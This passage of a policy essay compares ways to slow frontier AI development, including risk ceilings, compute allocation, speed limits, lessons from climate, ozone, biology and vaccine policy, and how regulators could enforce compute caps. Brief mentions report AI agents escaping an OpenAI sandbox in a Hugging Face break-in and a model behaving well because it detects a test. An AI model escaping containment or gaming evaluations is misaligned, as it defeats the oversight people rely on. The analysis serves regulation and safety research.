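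### Fixing the hazard or fixing the dates

A regulator could also set the level of risk directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways of pacing AI that the AI Futures Project proposed. A ceiling on the hazard rate fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, while the danger varies under a fixed allocation of compute, which sets the dates at which AI reaches each capability level.

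The regulator does not know how productive safety research is. Gan again assumes a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. He also assumes that a month of safety research with its usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of the hazard from all later models.

His regulator promises that the combined hazard from three developers will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each developer. It also promises that no stage of progress will arrive more than 12 months late, so that the leading country keeps its lead.

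Simple arithmetic shows when these promises conflict:

1. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. With all compute devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay.

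The task can be finished by the deadline if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57 percent as productive, the task cannot be finished in time, and no policy can keep both promises. The 57 percent threshold is itself optimistic, because it assumes that no compute goes to developing the model.

A fixed allocation of compute avoids missing the deadline. In Gan's version, capability research gets 7.7 percent of compute and safety research gets 25 percent, so the takeoff period always ends 12 months late. The table compares this allocation with a ceiling that requires developers to slow down only when they reach it and to move the freed compute into safety research. Gan adjusts the danger in each row so that the probability at full speed stays at 75 percent.

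| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Probability of catastrophe under the ceiling | Delay under fixed allocation | Probability of catastrophe under fixed allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

The ceiling does badly because it limits the hazard in each month but not the total. A monthly hazard of 0.0492 for 30 months gives a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. Developers in this version also do most of their extra safety work late, when they are already close to the ceiling. A limit on the cumulative hazard would control the total directly. Keeping the probability of catastrophe to 10 percent would require a limit of about 0.105 over the whole period.

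The fixed allocation has a weakness too. It would raise the probability from 75 to about 80 percent if safety research achieved nothing, because developers would spend longer operating dangerous models. Gan also compared the two policies in ten versions of the safety technology, setting each policy to use a year of delay. The fixed allocation lowered the probability by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the ceiling's effect ranged from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall. The ceiling did slightly better in two versions, in which safety research became more productive as models improved or as compute grew.

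### Learning first and then resuming development

Developers can meet the same ceiling much more safely by doing the safety work early. In the plan Gan calls "learn-then-replay", they devote all their compute to safety research for 12 months and then follow the full-speed path a year late. By then their compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety research.

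This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The full-speed figure assumes more productive research. If the models themselves are equally dangerous, less productive research would raise it above 75 percent, so the comparison understates the improvement. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results do not show whether any policy can keep both promises.

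Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, but they receive nothing for the first 30 months. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months regardless, but developers with no revenue from customers for that long would struggle to buy it.

If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, a milder version would be enough. Developers would devote all compute to safety for only 7.5 months, then give 21 percent to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, but still about half of those in the first two years. If productivity was exactly as assumed, the probability of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

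Bostrom's advice, by contrast, was often to reach human-level AI quickly and pause then. Gan compares an early pause with a late one by calculating how much cumulative hazard a month's pause saves, assuming development then continues as before:

mA − w.

Here m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of operating the current model. At the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual share, the saving is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It becomes negative just before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and less hazard remains for new research to reduce.

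A later pause can still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. When Gan assumed that productivity triples over the takeoff period and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moved to about month 9. Pausing then gave a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, so waiting helped little even under assumptions that favour it.

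### What would change the answer

The main inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project, as in Gan's race model, and here they include the year of acceptable delay. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from the group's example of a risk ceiling that lowers the probability from 75 to 40 percent. To get a monthly figure, he treated that ceiling as a 12-month pause at the start. The 8.3 percent therefore comes from one forecast and one interpretation of it, not from an experiment.

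The next table gives the two limits on productivity under different assumptions, each as a percentage of the assumed value. The last two rows apply Gan's equations to stricter promises than he considered.

| Assumption | No policy works below | Learning first works above |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 57% | 69% |
| Half of early safety knowledge is lost | 49% | 107% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 50% | 59% |
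| Ceiling is half as high | 67% | 79% |
| Deadline allows 6 months of delay | 72% | 91% |

Losing early knowledge most weakens the case for learning first. A slower takeoff makes the promises easier to keep, but customers would have to wait four years, which raises the share of five-year services they forgo from 13 to 43 percent.

A lower probability of catastrophe at full speed does not change the limits if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. If that probability were 10 percent, the matching ceiling would be 0.0037 a month. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, the promise would be easier to keep but would allow a much larger share of the danger at full speed.

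Gan also assumes that a step to higher capability is equally dangerous however quickly developers take it. In his model, an early 12-month pause therefore lowers the probability by nearly 5 points even if nobody learns anything from it, because developers resume with more compute and so spend less time with dangerous models. If moving faster makes each step more dangerous, the rapid catch-up could raise the risk instead.

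### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

The regulator may also learn that the technology is more or less dangerous than it thought. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that can learn about a technology by expanding it and seeing what happens, or by holding it at its current level and waiting for evidence. Expansion is irreversible. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm than society does or gains disproportionately from success.

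Using only its own information, the regulator first works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge. It then caps the company's expansion at that pace and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

For example, suppose the next capability level would bring society a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 60 if it is dangerous. If the regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance of danger, society can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the regulator keeps the cap where it is. A company that counts only a quarter of the harm expects a gain of 5 and would like to go ahead. If new evidence lowers the chance of danger to 10 percent, society can expect a gain of 3. The regulator may then raise the cap, or wait longer because it could not reverse the step.

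Now suppose the company's private tests suggest a 50 percent chance of danger. The company would expect to lose 2.5 by going up to the cap, so it voluntarily stays below it, which spares society an expected loss of 25. When even a company that takes too much risk chooses to slow down, society has a stronger reason than the company to want that. The cap therefore lets the company act on bad test results without having to reveal them.

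Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this adaptive speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. Society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator controlled the technology itself, however the company learns and however strongly it favours risk within the model's assumptions. No policy can guarantee more, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator never has reason to swap for a clearly better one.

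This guarantee concerns expected value and does not limit the probability of catastrophe. If the regulator wrongly thought the chance of danger was 5 percent, it could allow the step in the example and cause a disaster. The proof also covers only one company, so it leaves out racing. A company may instead be too cautious because outsiders receive much of the benefit, and a cap cannot speed it up. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, and they doubt that AI development needed one in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause.

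### What a regulator would need to learn

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if people can also make the technology safer over time. But the regulator then needs to know how quickly waiting reduces the danger, which is close to the unknown quantity in Gan's model.

To support a promise, the regulator needs evidence that rules out low values for the productivity of safety research, not just an average estimate. The more low values it can rule out, the less customers have to give up. Amodei's argument that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago is encouraging, but it does not provide a lower bound.

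The regulator would also need to know whether safety methods keep working on stronger models. Developers could test this by applying one generation's methods, unadapted, to the next generation of models and recording how much protection remains. The effect of extra compute on the speed of research is also uncertain. Gan assumes that raising safety's share from 5 to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, makes research only 2.7 times as fast. If the true figure were lower, the 17.2 months would be too short.

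Measuring the hazard is a separate problem, but even rough evidence on the productivity of safety research could show that a promise cannot be kept. If the research were 40 percent as productive as assumed, the safety work would take at least 43 months, and the regulator would have to accept a higher ceiling, a delay of more than two years or a less dangerous final model.

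## Evidence from climate, ozone, biology and vaccine policy

The laws on frontier AI are too new to show which instrument works best, but governments have used the same instruments in other fields for decades. Climate policy provides evidence on whether research subsidies can replace a charge on the harm. The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals provides evidence on limits on quantity, two pauses in biology research on moratoria, and a vaccine fund on direct support where the funder can check the result.

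### Climate: subsidies without a carbon price

*Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation* (Fischer and Newell, 2008) compares six policies in a model of the American electricity industry. In the model, companies can invest in research on renewable energy during the first five years, which makes renewable power cheaper over the next 20. Each policy has to cut total emissions by 4.8 percent, as much as a price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide would.

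| Policy | Cost relative to an emissions price | Emissions cut in the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions price | 1.0 | 4.2% |
| Standard for emissions per unit of power | 1.4 | 3.9% |
| Tax on fossil-fuel power | 1.6 | 3.7% |
| Required share of renewables | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| Subsidy for renewable power | 2.5 | 2.9% |
| Subsidy for renewables research | 12.5 | 0.4% |

The research subsidy is by far the most expensive policy. It also came last in all 11 variations of the model, costing between 3.5 and 44 times as much as the emissions price. It gives power companies no reason to switch from coal to gas and their customers no reason to save electricity, so almost all of the emissions cut has to wait until renewables are cheap enough to displace fossil fuels on their own. For that to happen, the government would have to pay 88 percent of the cost of research, and companies would have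 to do about 41 times as much research.

Research subsidies are still worthwhile. Companies in the model capture only half the value of their research, so the government should pay half the cost. That subsidy makes society $0.2 billion a year better off, even before counting any benefit to the climate, but it cuts emissions by only 1.4 percent. It becomes expensive only when the government uses it in place of an emissions price. If the government combines it with a small subsidy for early use of renewables, an emissions price of $4.50 is enough to reach the target, and the whole package has a negative net cost. As the targeting principle suggests, each instrument works best when the government uses it for the problem it is meant to correct.

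The ranking applies to modest emissions cuts and gradual improvements in technology. Fischer and Newell expected research to matter more for deep cuts that need breakthroughs. Supporters of funding could fairly reply that controlling very capable AI may need breakthroughs too.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) studied the longer run in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. In their model, researchers build on earlier inventions and are drawn to the larger market, so without intervention they keep improving dirty technology. A carbon tax could redirect them, but a tax high enough to do so alone would restrict the economy more than current emissions justify. The best policy therefore combines a research subsidy to redirect researchers with a lower carbon tax to reduce current emissions.

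Delay is harmful in this model because it widens the gap between dirty and clean technology. If dirty technology improves by 2 percent a year for ten years while clean technology stands still, the gap grows by 22 percent, and clean technology then needs ten years of equally fast progress to restore the original gap.

Acemoglu and colleagues are more optimistic about subsidies than Fischer and Newell's ranking suggests. If clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes, a simple research subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster, and the government can end it once clean technology is ahead. If the two are weaker substitutes, the policy has to be permanent. If the economy needs both together, preventing disaster requires ending long-run growth.

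The climate models probably make subsidies look better than they would be for AI safety. A wind farm can replace a coal plant, but a monitoring system is an extra expense that the developer takes on when adding it to an AI model. Developers would switch to safe systems voluntarily only if research made those systems about as capable and cheap as unsafe ones. Until then, they would need another reason to use the findings.

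In other models, too, most of the benefit comes from the carbon price, but the amount a subsidy adds varies. In Adao, Narajabad and Temzelides (2022), *Renewable Technology Adoption Costs and Economic Growth*, a policy that corrects only for the spread of knowledge between renewable energy companies has a negligible effect on global temperatures, and large gains come only when a carbon tax is added. In *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026), a carbon price alone is worth as much as a 1.707 percent rise in consumption, and adding a renewable subsidy raises this to only 1.709 percent.

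### What American subsidies achieved

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was a large real-world test of subsidies without a national carbon price. Its clean energy tax credits mostly paid for building and running clean power plants, so they resemble payments to AI developers for using safety measures more than grants for safety research.

Clean investment rose by 64 percent from 2022 to 2024, according to *Impacts of the U.S. Inflation Reduction Act on Energy System Investments*. Some of that increase would have happened without the Act. American renewable capacity grew by 18.8 percent in the two years after the Act and 19.7 percent in the two years before, although changes in the wider economy may have hidden an effect.

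In *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, Balkir (2026) compared counties to separate the law's effect from those changes. The law gave a bonus to areas that depended on fossil-fuel jobs and had unemployment at or above the national average. Solar farms usually claim a credit on investment, which the bonus could raise from 30 to 40 percent of the cost. Similar counties with lower unemployment received only the standard credits.

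The favoured counties ended up with 33 percent more renewable capacity. When Balkir removed projects that companies had already planned, the difference fell to 11 percent. Even this may overstate the national effect if companies moved some projects from one county to another to collect the bonus.

A tax credit for AI safety would face the same problem. American officials at least had a record of what power companies planned to build over the next five years. Before announcing a safety credit, a government could ask developers for their planned safety budgets, so that it could later tell additional work from work already planned.

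It is also unclear whether the American credits were good value. *Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act and One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Bistline, Brown and Cui, 2026) reports that analysts across studies expected the 2022 law to roughly double the cut in emissions by 2035. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, puts the cost at $600 per metric ton of carbon dioxide for the whole law and $208 for its electricity subsidies in *The Abatement Costs of the IRA Energy Subsidies Are Rising*. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a ton at about $190. Even on a critic's figures, the electricity subsidies cost only slightly more than the damage they prevented, while the law as a whole cost about three times the damage it prevented.

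The subsidies were also easy to reverse. In 2025 Congress withdrew most of the grants and loans and began phasing out the credits for wind and solar power, as Bermel (2026) recounts in *Glass Half Full*. Congress did this even though support for state renewable energy requirements had risen by 5 percentage points in the favoured counties, according to Balkir. Models now project emissions closer to where they would have been without the 2022 law. But Bistline and colleagues expect investment to stay near the top of its historical range, because solar, wind and batteries have become competitive. Subsidising a technology can have lasting effects if it eventually pays for itself, but many AI safety measures may never do so.

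### When several climate policies work together

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of actual climate policies, covering about 1,500 policies in 41 countries. The study first searched for sudden falls in emissions relative to other countries, then looked for policies that had started or become stricter within two years of each fall. It found 69 large falls, averaging 19 percent of emissions in the sector concerned, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy.

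About 70 percent of the matched falls coincided with two or more policies. This is weaker evidence for combining policies than it seems, because countries adopt so many climate policies that a two-year window will often contain several by chance. A more useful result is that subsidies, bans and efficiency rules had larger effects when governments combined them with taxes or other price incentives than when they used them alone (INET Oxford, *Our climate policy explorer shows which climate policies have succeeded*).

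A carbon price was not always necessary to cut emissions. INET Oxford's *Background* describes how American transport emissions fell by about 8.2 percent from 2008 under a combination of subsidies and performance standards. Pricing was also not always enough. The OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) reports that researchers found no case in which pricing produced a large fall in emissions from electricity in developing countries, partly because prices there were too low. The evidence therefore suggests that a subsidy needs to be combined with a policy that makes companies reduce the harm, and that this policy can be a standard rather than a price. A standard may be more practical for frontier AI, because nobody can measure expected harm the way a meter measures fuel.

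### Ozone: a limit that created its own substitutes

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. That ozone protects people from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

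Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their production and use of the main CFCs, then cut both in half by the end of the 1990s. They soon tightened the limit, and in 1992 agreed to end nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch to other chemicals. Countries have now eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls. According to a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

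Researchers disagree about how much of this the treaty caused. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without it and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. But they assumed that CFC production would have kept growing by 3 percent a year, which is the point in dispute. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler pointed out that many countries had cut their emissions in the late 1980s by more than the treaty yet required. They suspected that the treaty largely codified cuts that countries wanted to make anyway.

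The United States had a strong self-interest in the 1987 limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. American officials estimated that the limits would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. By their figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone.

Murdoch and Sandler's argument explains the first cuts better than the last ones, because replacing the gas in spray cans was cheap, while replacing it in refrigerators and insulation was harder. Some of the early cuts may also have happened because companies expected the limits. In 1990 the United States added a tax on CFCs, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the limits.

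The development of CFC substitutes is the part of the ozone case most relevant to AI. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, studied alternatives in the 1970s but cut this work back around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986, as negotiations accelerated, and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Companies therefore did much of the safety research themselves because they expected a limit. A credible future limit on dangerous AI systems might similarly make developers pay for research that would let them keep selling.

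A limit could also address developers' fear of falling behind. DuPont had little reason to replace cheap CFCs while its rivals kept selling them, but a rule for every producer created a market for the replacement. A handful of developers build frontier AI, much as a few companies made most of the world's CFCs.

A replacement for a CFC only had to keep a refrigerator cold without harming ozone, but the danger of frontier AI may come from the same abilities that customers pay for, such as finding flaws in software or working for days without supervision. Narrower systems could replace general ones for some tasks, but a limit on capability would often remove abilities that have no substitute, which would make it much more expensive than the limit on CFCs.

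Substitutes can bring their own dangers. Many replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to reduce those as well. Developers under a compute cap would look for more efficient training methods as a substitute for compute, which could put dangerous capabilities within reach of many more people.

### Biology: how two pauses ended

By 1973 biologists could insert genes from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into bacteria. No law required anyone to comply, but nobody is known to have broken the pause.

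The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions. Riskier experiments would need stronger containment, and the most dangerous would still have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these precautions into binding rules for the laboratories it funded.

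Scientists did little experimental safety work during the pause and mostly used the time to agree on precautions. One idea at Asilomar was to work with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a team led by Roy Curtiss in Alabama then spent more than a year creating such a strain. Direct tests of the danger came only in the late 1970s, when NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 as such evidence accumulated.

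The pause led to a standard that allowed scientists to gather evidence while working under containment. The pause probably prevented no disaster, since the experiments turned out to be safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared. It was a success because it started quickly, scientists complied with it, and it ended with a workable rule.

AI developers would find the biologists' approach harder to copy. The biologists were mostly academics who had little to lose from a short delay, and Genentech, the company that first made the technique into a large business, was founded only in 1976. The NIH could also withdraw a laboratory's funding, while frontier developers pay for their own research. Finally, scientists could test a weakened bacterium as a form of containment, whereas the Hugging Face break-in began when agents got out of a sandbox that OpenAI was relying on.

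The second pause began in October 2014, after several accidents at American government laboratories. It stopped new federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The NIH first halted 21 projects and later allowed 10 to continue.

During this pause, the government commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and asked an advisory board for recommendations. Gryphon compared the dangers of different experiments but could not say how often accidents would happen, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories. The government ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals, although it had not established that the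 research was safe.

Only a handful of projects went through that special review, and scientists and politicians still argue about whether some American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan should have counted as gain-of-function. In 2024 the government announced a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Officials missed the deadline, which left the United States with a second funding pause, more than a decade after the first, and no agreed rule to follow it.

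The biologists in 1975 could sort experiments by danger and match each group with a precaution. Those who debated gain-of-function research had to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against uncertain benefits, and more time did little to resolve that trade-off. Frontier AI looks more like gain-of-function research. An AI pause would be more useful if the government first decided what evidence it wanted and who would collect it, since neither pause in biology produced much experimental evidence by itself.

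Both pauses ended, but a temporary moratorium can become permanent, as Bostrom warned could happen with AI. In March 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany shut its oldest reactors for a planned three months, and they never reopened.

### Vaccines: paying for a result

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year when donors decided to act in 2007. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines for the strains in poorer countries were in late-stage trials. The main problem was getting companies to build enough factories.

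*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) analyses underinvestment in vaccine capacity as a hold-up problem. Once a company has built a factory, a buyer can bargain the price down until it barely covers the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory or none at all. An advance market commitment is a promise, made before the company invests, to pay extra for a vaccine that meets set requirements, in return for which the company accepts a limit on its price.

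Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Companies could compete for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose, and each received a share of the fund in proportion to the capacity it promised. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the expected need, could therefore earn $225 million from the fund. If the fund had paid a fixed bonus for each dose, a single supplier with a small factory could have slowly collected all the money.

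GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India qualified in 2019. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the programme had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the original price, the vaccine cost only $83 for each year of healthy life it saved. By 2018, nearly half the children in eligible countries were covered, a higher share than in the rest of the world.

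These figures show that the pneumococcal vaccine was worth buying, but not that the commitment caused the purchases. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. As a rough test, they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the international organisation GAVI also bought over a similar period, but without a commitment. Coverage in GAVI's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had caught up only as fast as for the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised.

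The comparison is weak because it relies on only one other vaccine, and the three economists had helped to design the programme. The outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* recommended further checks on the estimates. Even so, the commitment would be worthwhile even if it explained only a small part of the success. If it accounted for a tenth of the lives saved, the fund would have spent about $21,000 for each of those lives, not counting the basic price of the doses.

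Activists objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. The companies kept supplying the vaccine when the price later fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start. They argue that underpaying would have been far worse than overpaying. In one of their calculations, $3.50 is better than $2 if the lower price creates even a 4 percent risk that the companies refuse, although that threshold depends on how else the donors could have used the money.

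A government could use the same approach for AI safety tools that already work in the laboratory. It might promise to pay for a monitoring system that catches a set share of planted sabotage, with the payment depending on how many developers run it on their most capable models. Unlike a research grant, this would pay only for tools that developers use. Developers could also pay part of the cost. Kremer and colleagues favour such contributions for products still far from the market, because a product can meet a technical specification and still be of little use.

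The case is weaker evidence about problems that researchers don't yet know how to solve. The pneumococcal vaccines were nearly finished when the programme began, so it tested whether a promise could expand production rather than bring about an invention. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), who also examined the American Covid-19 vaccine programme in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, think such commitments are highly promising but need other measures alongside them.

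It is also easier to check whether a vaccine works than whether an AI safety tool does. Researchers can count infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and doctors will see strains that the vaccine doesn't cover in their patients if those strains begin to spread. An AI model might behave well during a test because it has detected the test, and a safety tool that works on this year's models may fail on next year's.

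## What regulators must observe to enforce each instrument

A regulator has to find out what frontier AI developers do inside their own data centres to enforce any of these instruments. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that developers know which data, models and training methods they use, while the regulator has to prove a violation. The instrument that looks best in theory can therefore fail because the regulator can't tell whether developers comply.

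### When a penalty deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 article, treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. An offender gains G and pays a penalty F with probability p. If U is the offender's utility, the expected utility of the offence is

pU(G − F) + (1 − p)U(G).

For an offender who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes to G − pF, so the penalty deters if

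pF > G.

Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests raises a developer's chance of arriving first by 1 percentage point, and that arriving first is worth $100 billion. The developer's expected gain from skipping the tests is then $1 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter it even if the state caught every violation. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $40 billion in revenue would be $1.2 billion, which deters only if the probability that the regulator both detects and proves a violation is above 83 percent. If the regulator notices half of all violations and can prove half of those, that probability is only 25 percent.

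Losses beyond the fine lower the p needed to deter a violation. If the developer would also lose $3 billion of business when the violation came to light, a p of 24 percent would be enough. The regulator could also take away the gain, for instance by ordering the developer to withdraw the model. The condition then becomes pF > (1 − p)G, and the EU fine deters if p is above 45 percent. But the developer may already have used the model to build its successor, and that advantage is hard to take back.

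Becker points out that raising the penalty is cheaper than raising the chance of conviction, which requires more police and courts. For offenders who are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy in his model is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. This doesn't work well for AI developers, because at a 2 percent chance of conviction, the fine needed to deter a violation that gains $1 billion would have to exceed $50 billion, more than the developer's annual revenue. Becker adds that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe.

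*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to data protection in India. In its illustrative example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while a violation could cost 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. A 2.9 percent chance of incurring that loss is enough to deter violations, so the regulator's ability to detect them matters more than the size of the fine. For frontier AI, American state penalties are also too small to deter violations.

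Deterring cheating can also require a lower chance of detection than preventing it. In an example of a pause between countries, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, although 68 percent of attempts would still succeed. A regulator worried about catastrophe would want a higher chance of detection, in case a developer misjudged its own interests and cheated anyway.

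### Telling safety work from capability work

To subsidise safety research, regulators must be able to recognise it. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult, because developers know more about their research than auditors do, and most of that research will probably mix safety and capability. Inspecting the hardware would help little. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so the same chips can do safety research one day and capability research the next.

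Under Becker's condition, the penalties for relabelling would have to be heavy. A developer that relabels $1 billion of capability work to claim a 25 percent tax credit gains $250 million. If auditors catch one false claim in five, deterring the developer requires a loss of more than $1.25 billion when it is caught, including repayment of the credit.

Compulsory publication would discourage relabelling. But a developer that has to publish all its code may keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that most need it.

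The AI Futures Project would therefore begin by requiring developers to devote about 5 percent of their compute to published safety research, a share small enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability. Auditors with access to the full records could approve redactions but would ensure that the developer published any capability advances. If the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, the government could raise the share to about 25 percent. The group considers a private alternative about as good, in which auditors estimate how much the developer's own models would gain from the research. This would require much of the judgement that publication avoids.

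### Measuring compute for a tax

To enforce a tax on compute, regulators mainly need to count chips and the hours they run. Tax inspectors can check a developer's figures against its chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts. LawAI, a legal research institute, also favours using compute to determine which models a law should cover, because compute can be measured and verified. It warns that any threshold will become obsolete, so regulators need to be able to update it quickly.

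Taxing only research compute is harder. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but a developer could sell model access to another company, which would use the model to generate training data and sell the data back. The developer's records would show this as ordinary customer use. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and that auditors inside each company check that they comply.

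### Finding the chips

A compute cap requires the regulator to know where large numbers of chips are and what they are being used for. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records showing how its training produced that snapshot, and inspectors would track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. In 2024 Girish Sastry and colleagues made the broader case for governing AI through compute, arguing that governments can detect and quantify compute.

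In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that inspectors could control chips at known sites, if necessary by cutting the power. Tracking new chips is also feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

Existing chips at hidden sites are the main problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but its search for large data centres located only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

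The next table combines their findings on visibility with the time each site would need to train a model. The training times are for chips equivalent to an Nvidia H100, each assumed to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Chips at the site | How visible the site is | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 29 days | 7 hours |
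| 10,000 | Satellites can usually see its large cooling plant | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Its cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 9.5 months |

Regulators could use monitoring to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, but could not reliably enforce the cap of 10²⁴ in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. As algorithms improve, dangerous training will need less compute, so the government will have to lower the cap, and violations will become harder to find.

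The evidence on satellites comes from a single analysis, which found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 chips) and missed all the smaller ones. It assumed that nobody was hiding the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. That possibility matters more for an agreement between countries than for a national cap on a few well-known developers.

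Inspectors would probably have to work on site at first. According to the draft treaty, chip owners could bypass today's remote monitoring, so chips without inspectors would have to stay switched off until remote monitoring matures.

Regulators enforcing a compute cap would also miss much algorithmic research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Testing whether an idea works at scale often takes far more compute, which makes the research easier to detect. The paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, from code reviews to sting operations, but some are not ready for use.

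### Seeing what the chips do

Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under six rules for slowing development:

| Rule | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Lag on the models used for research | Which model capability research uses |
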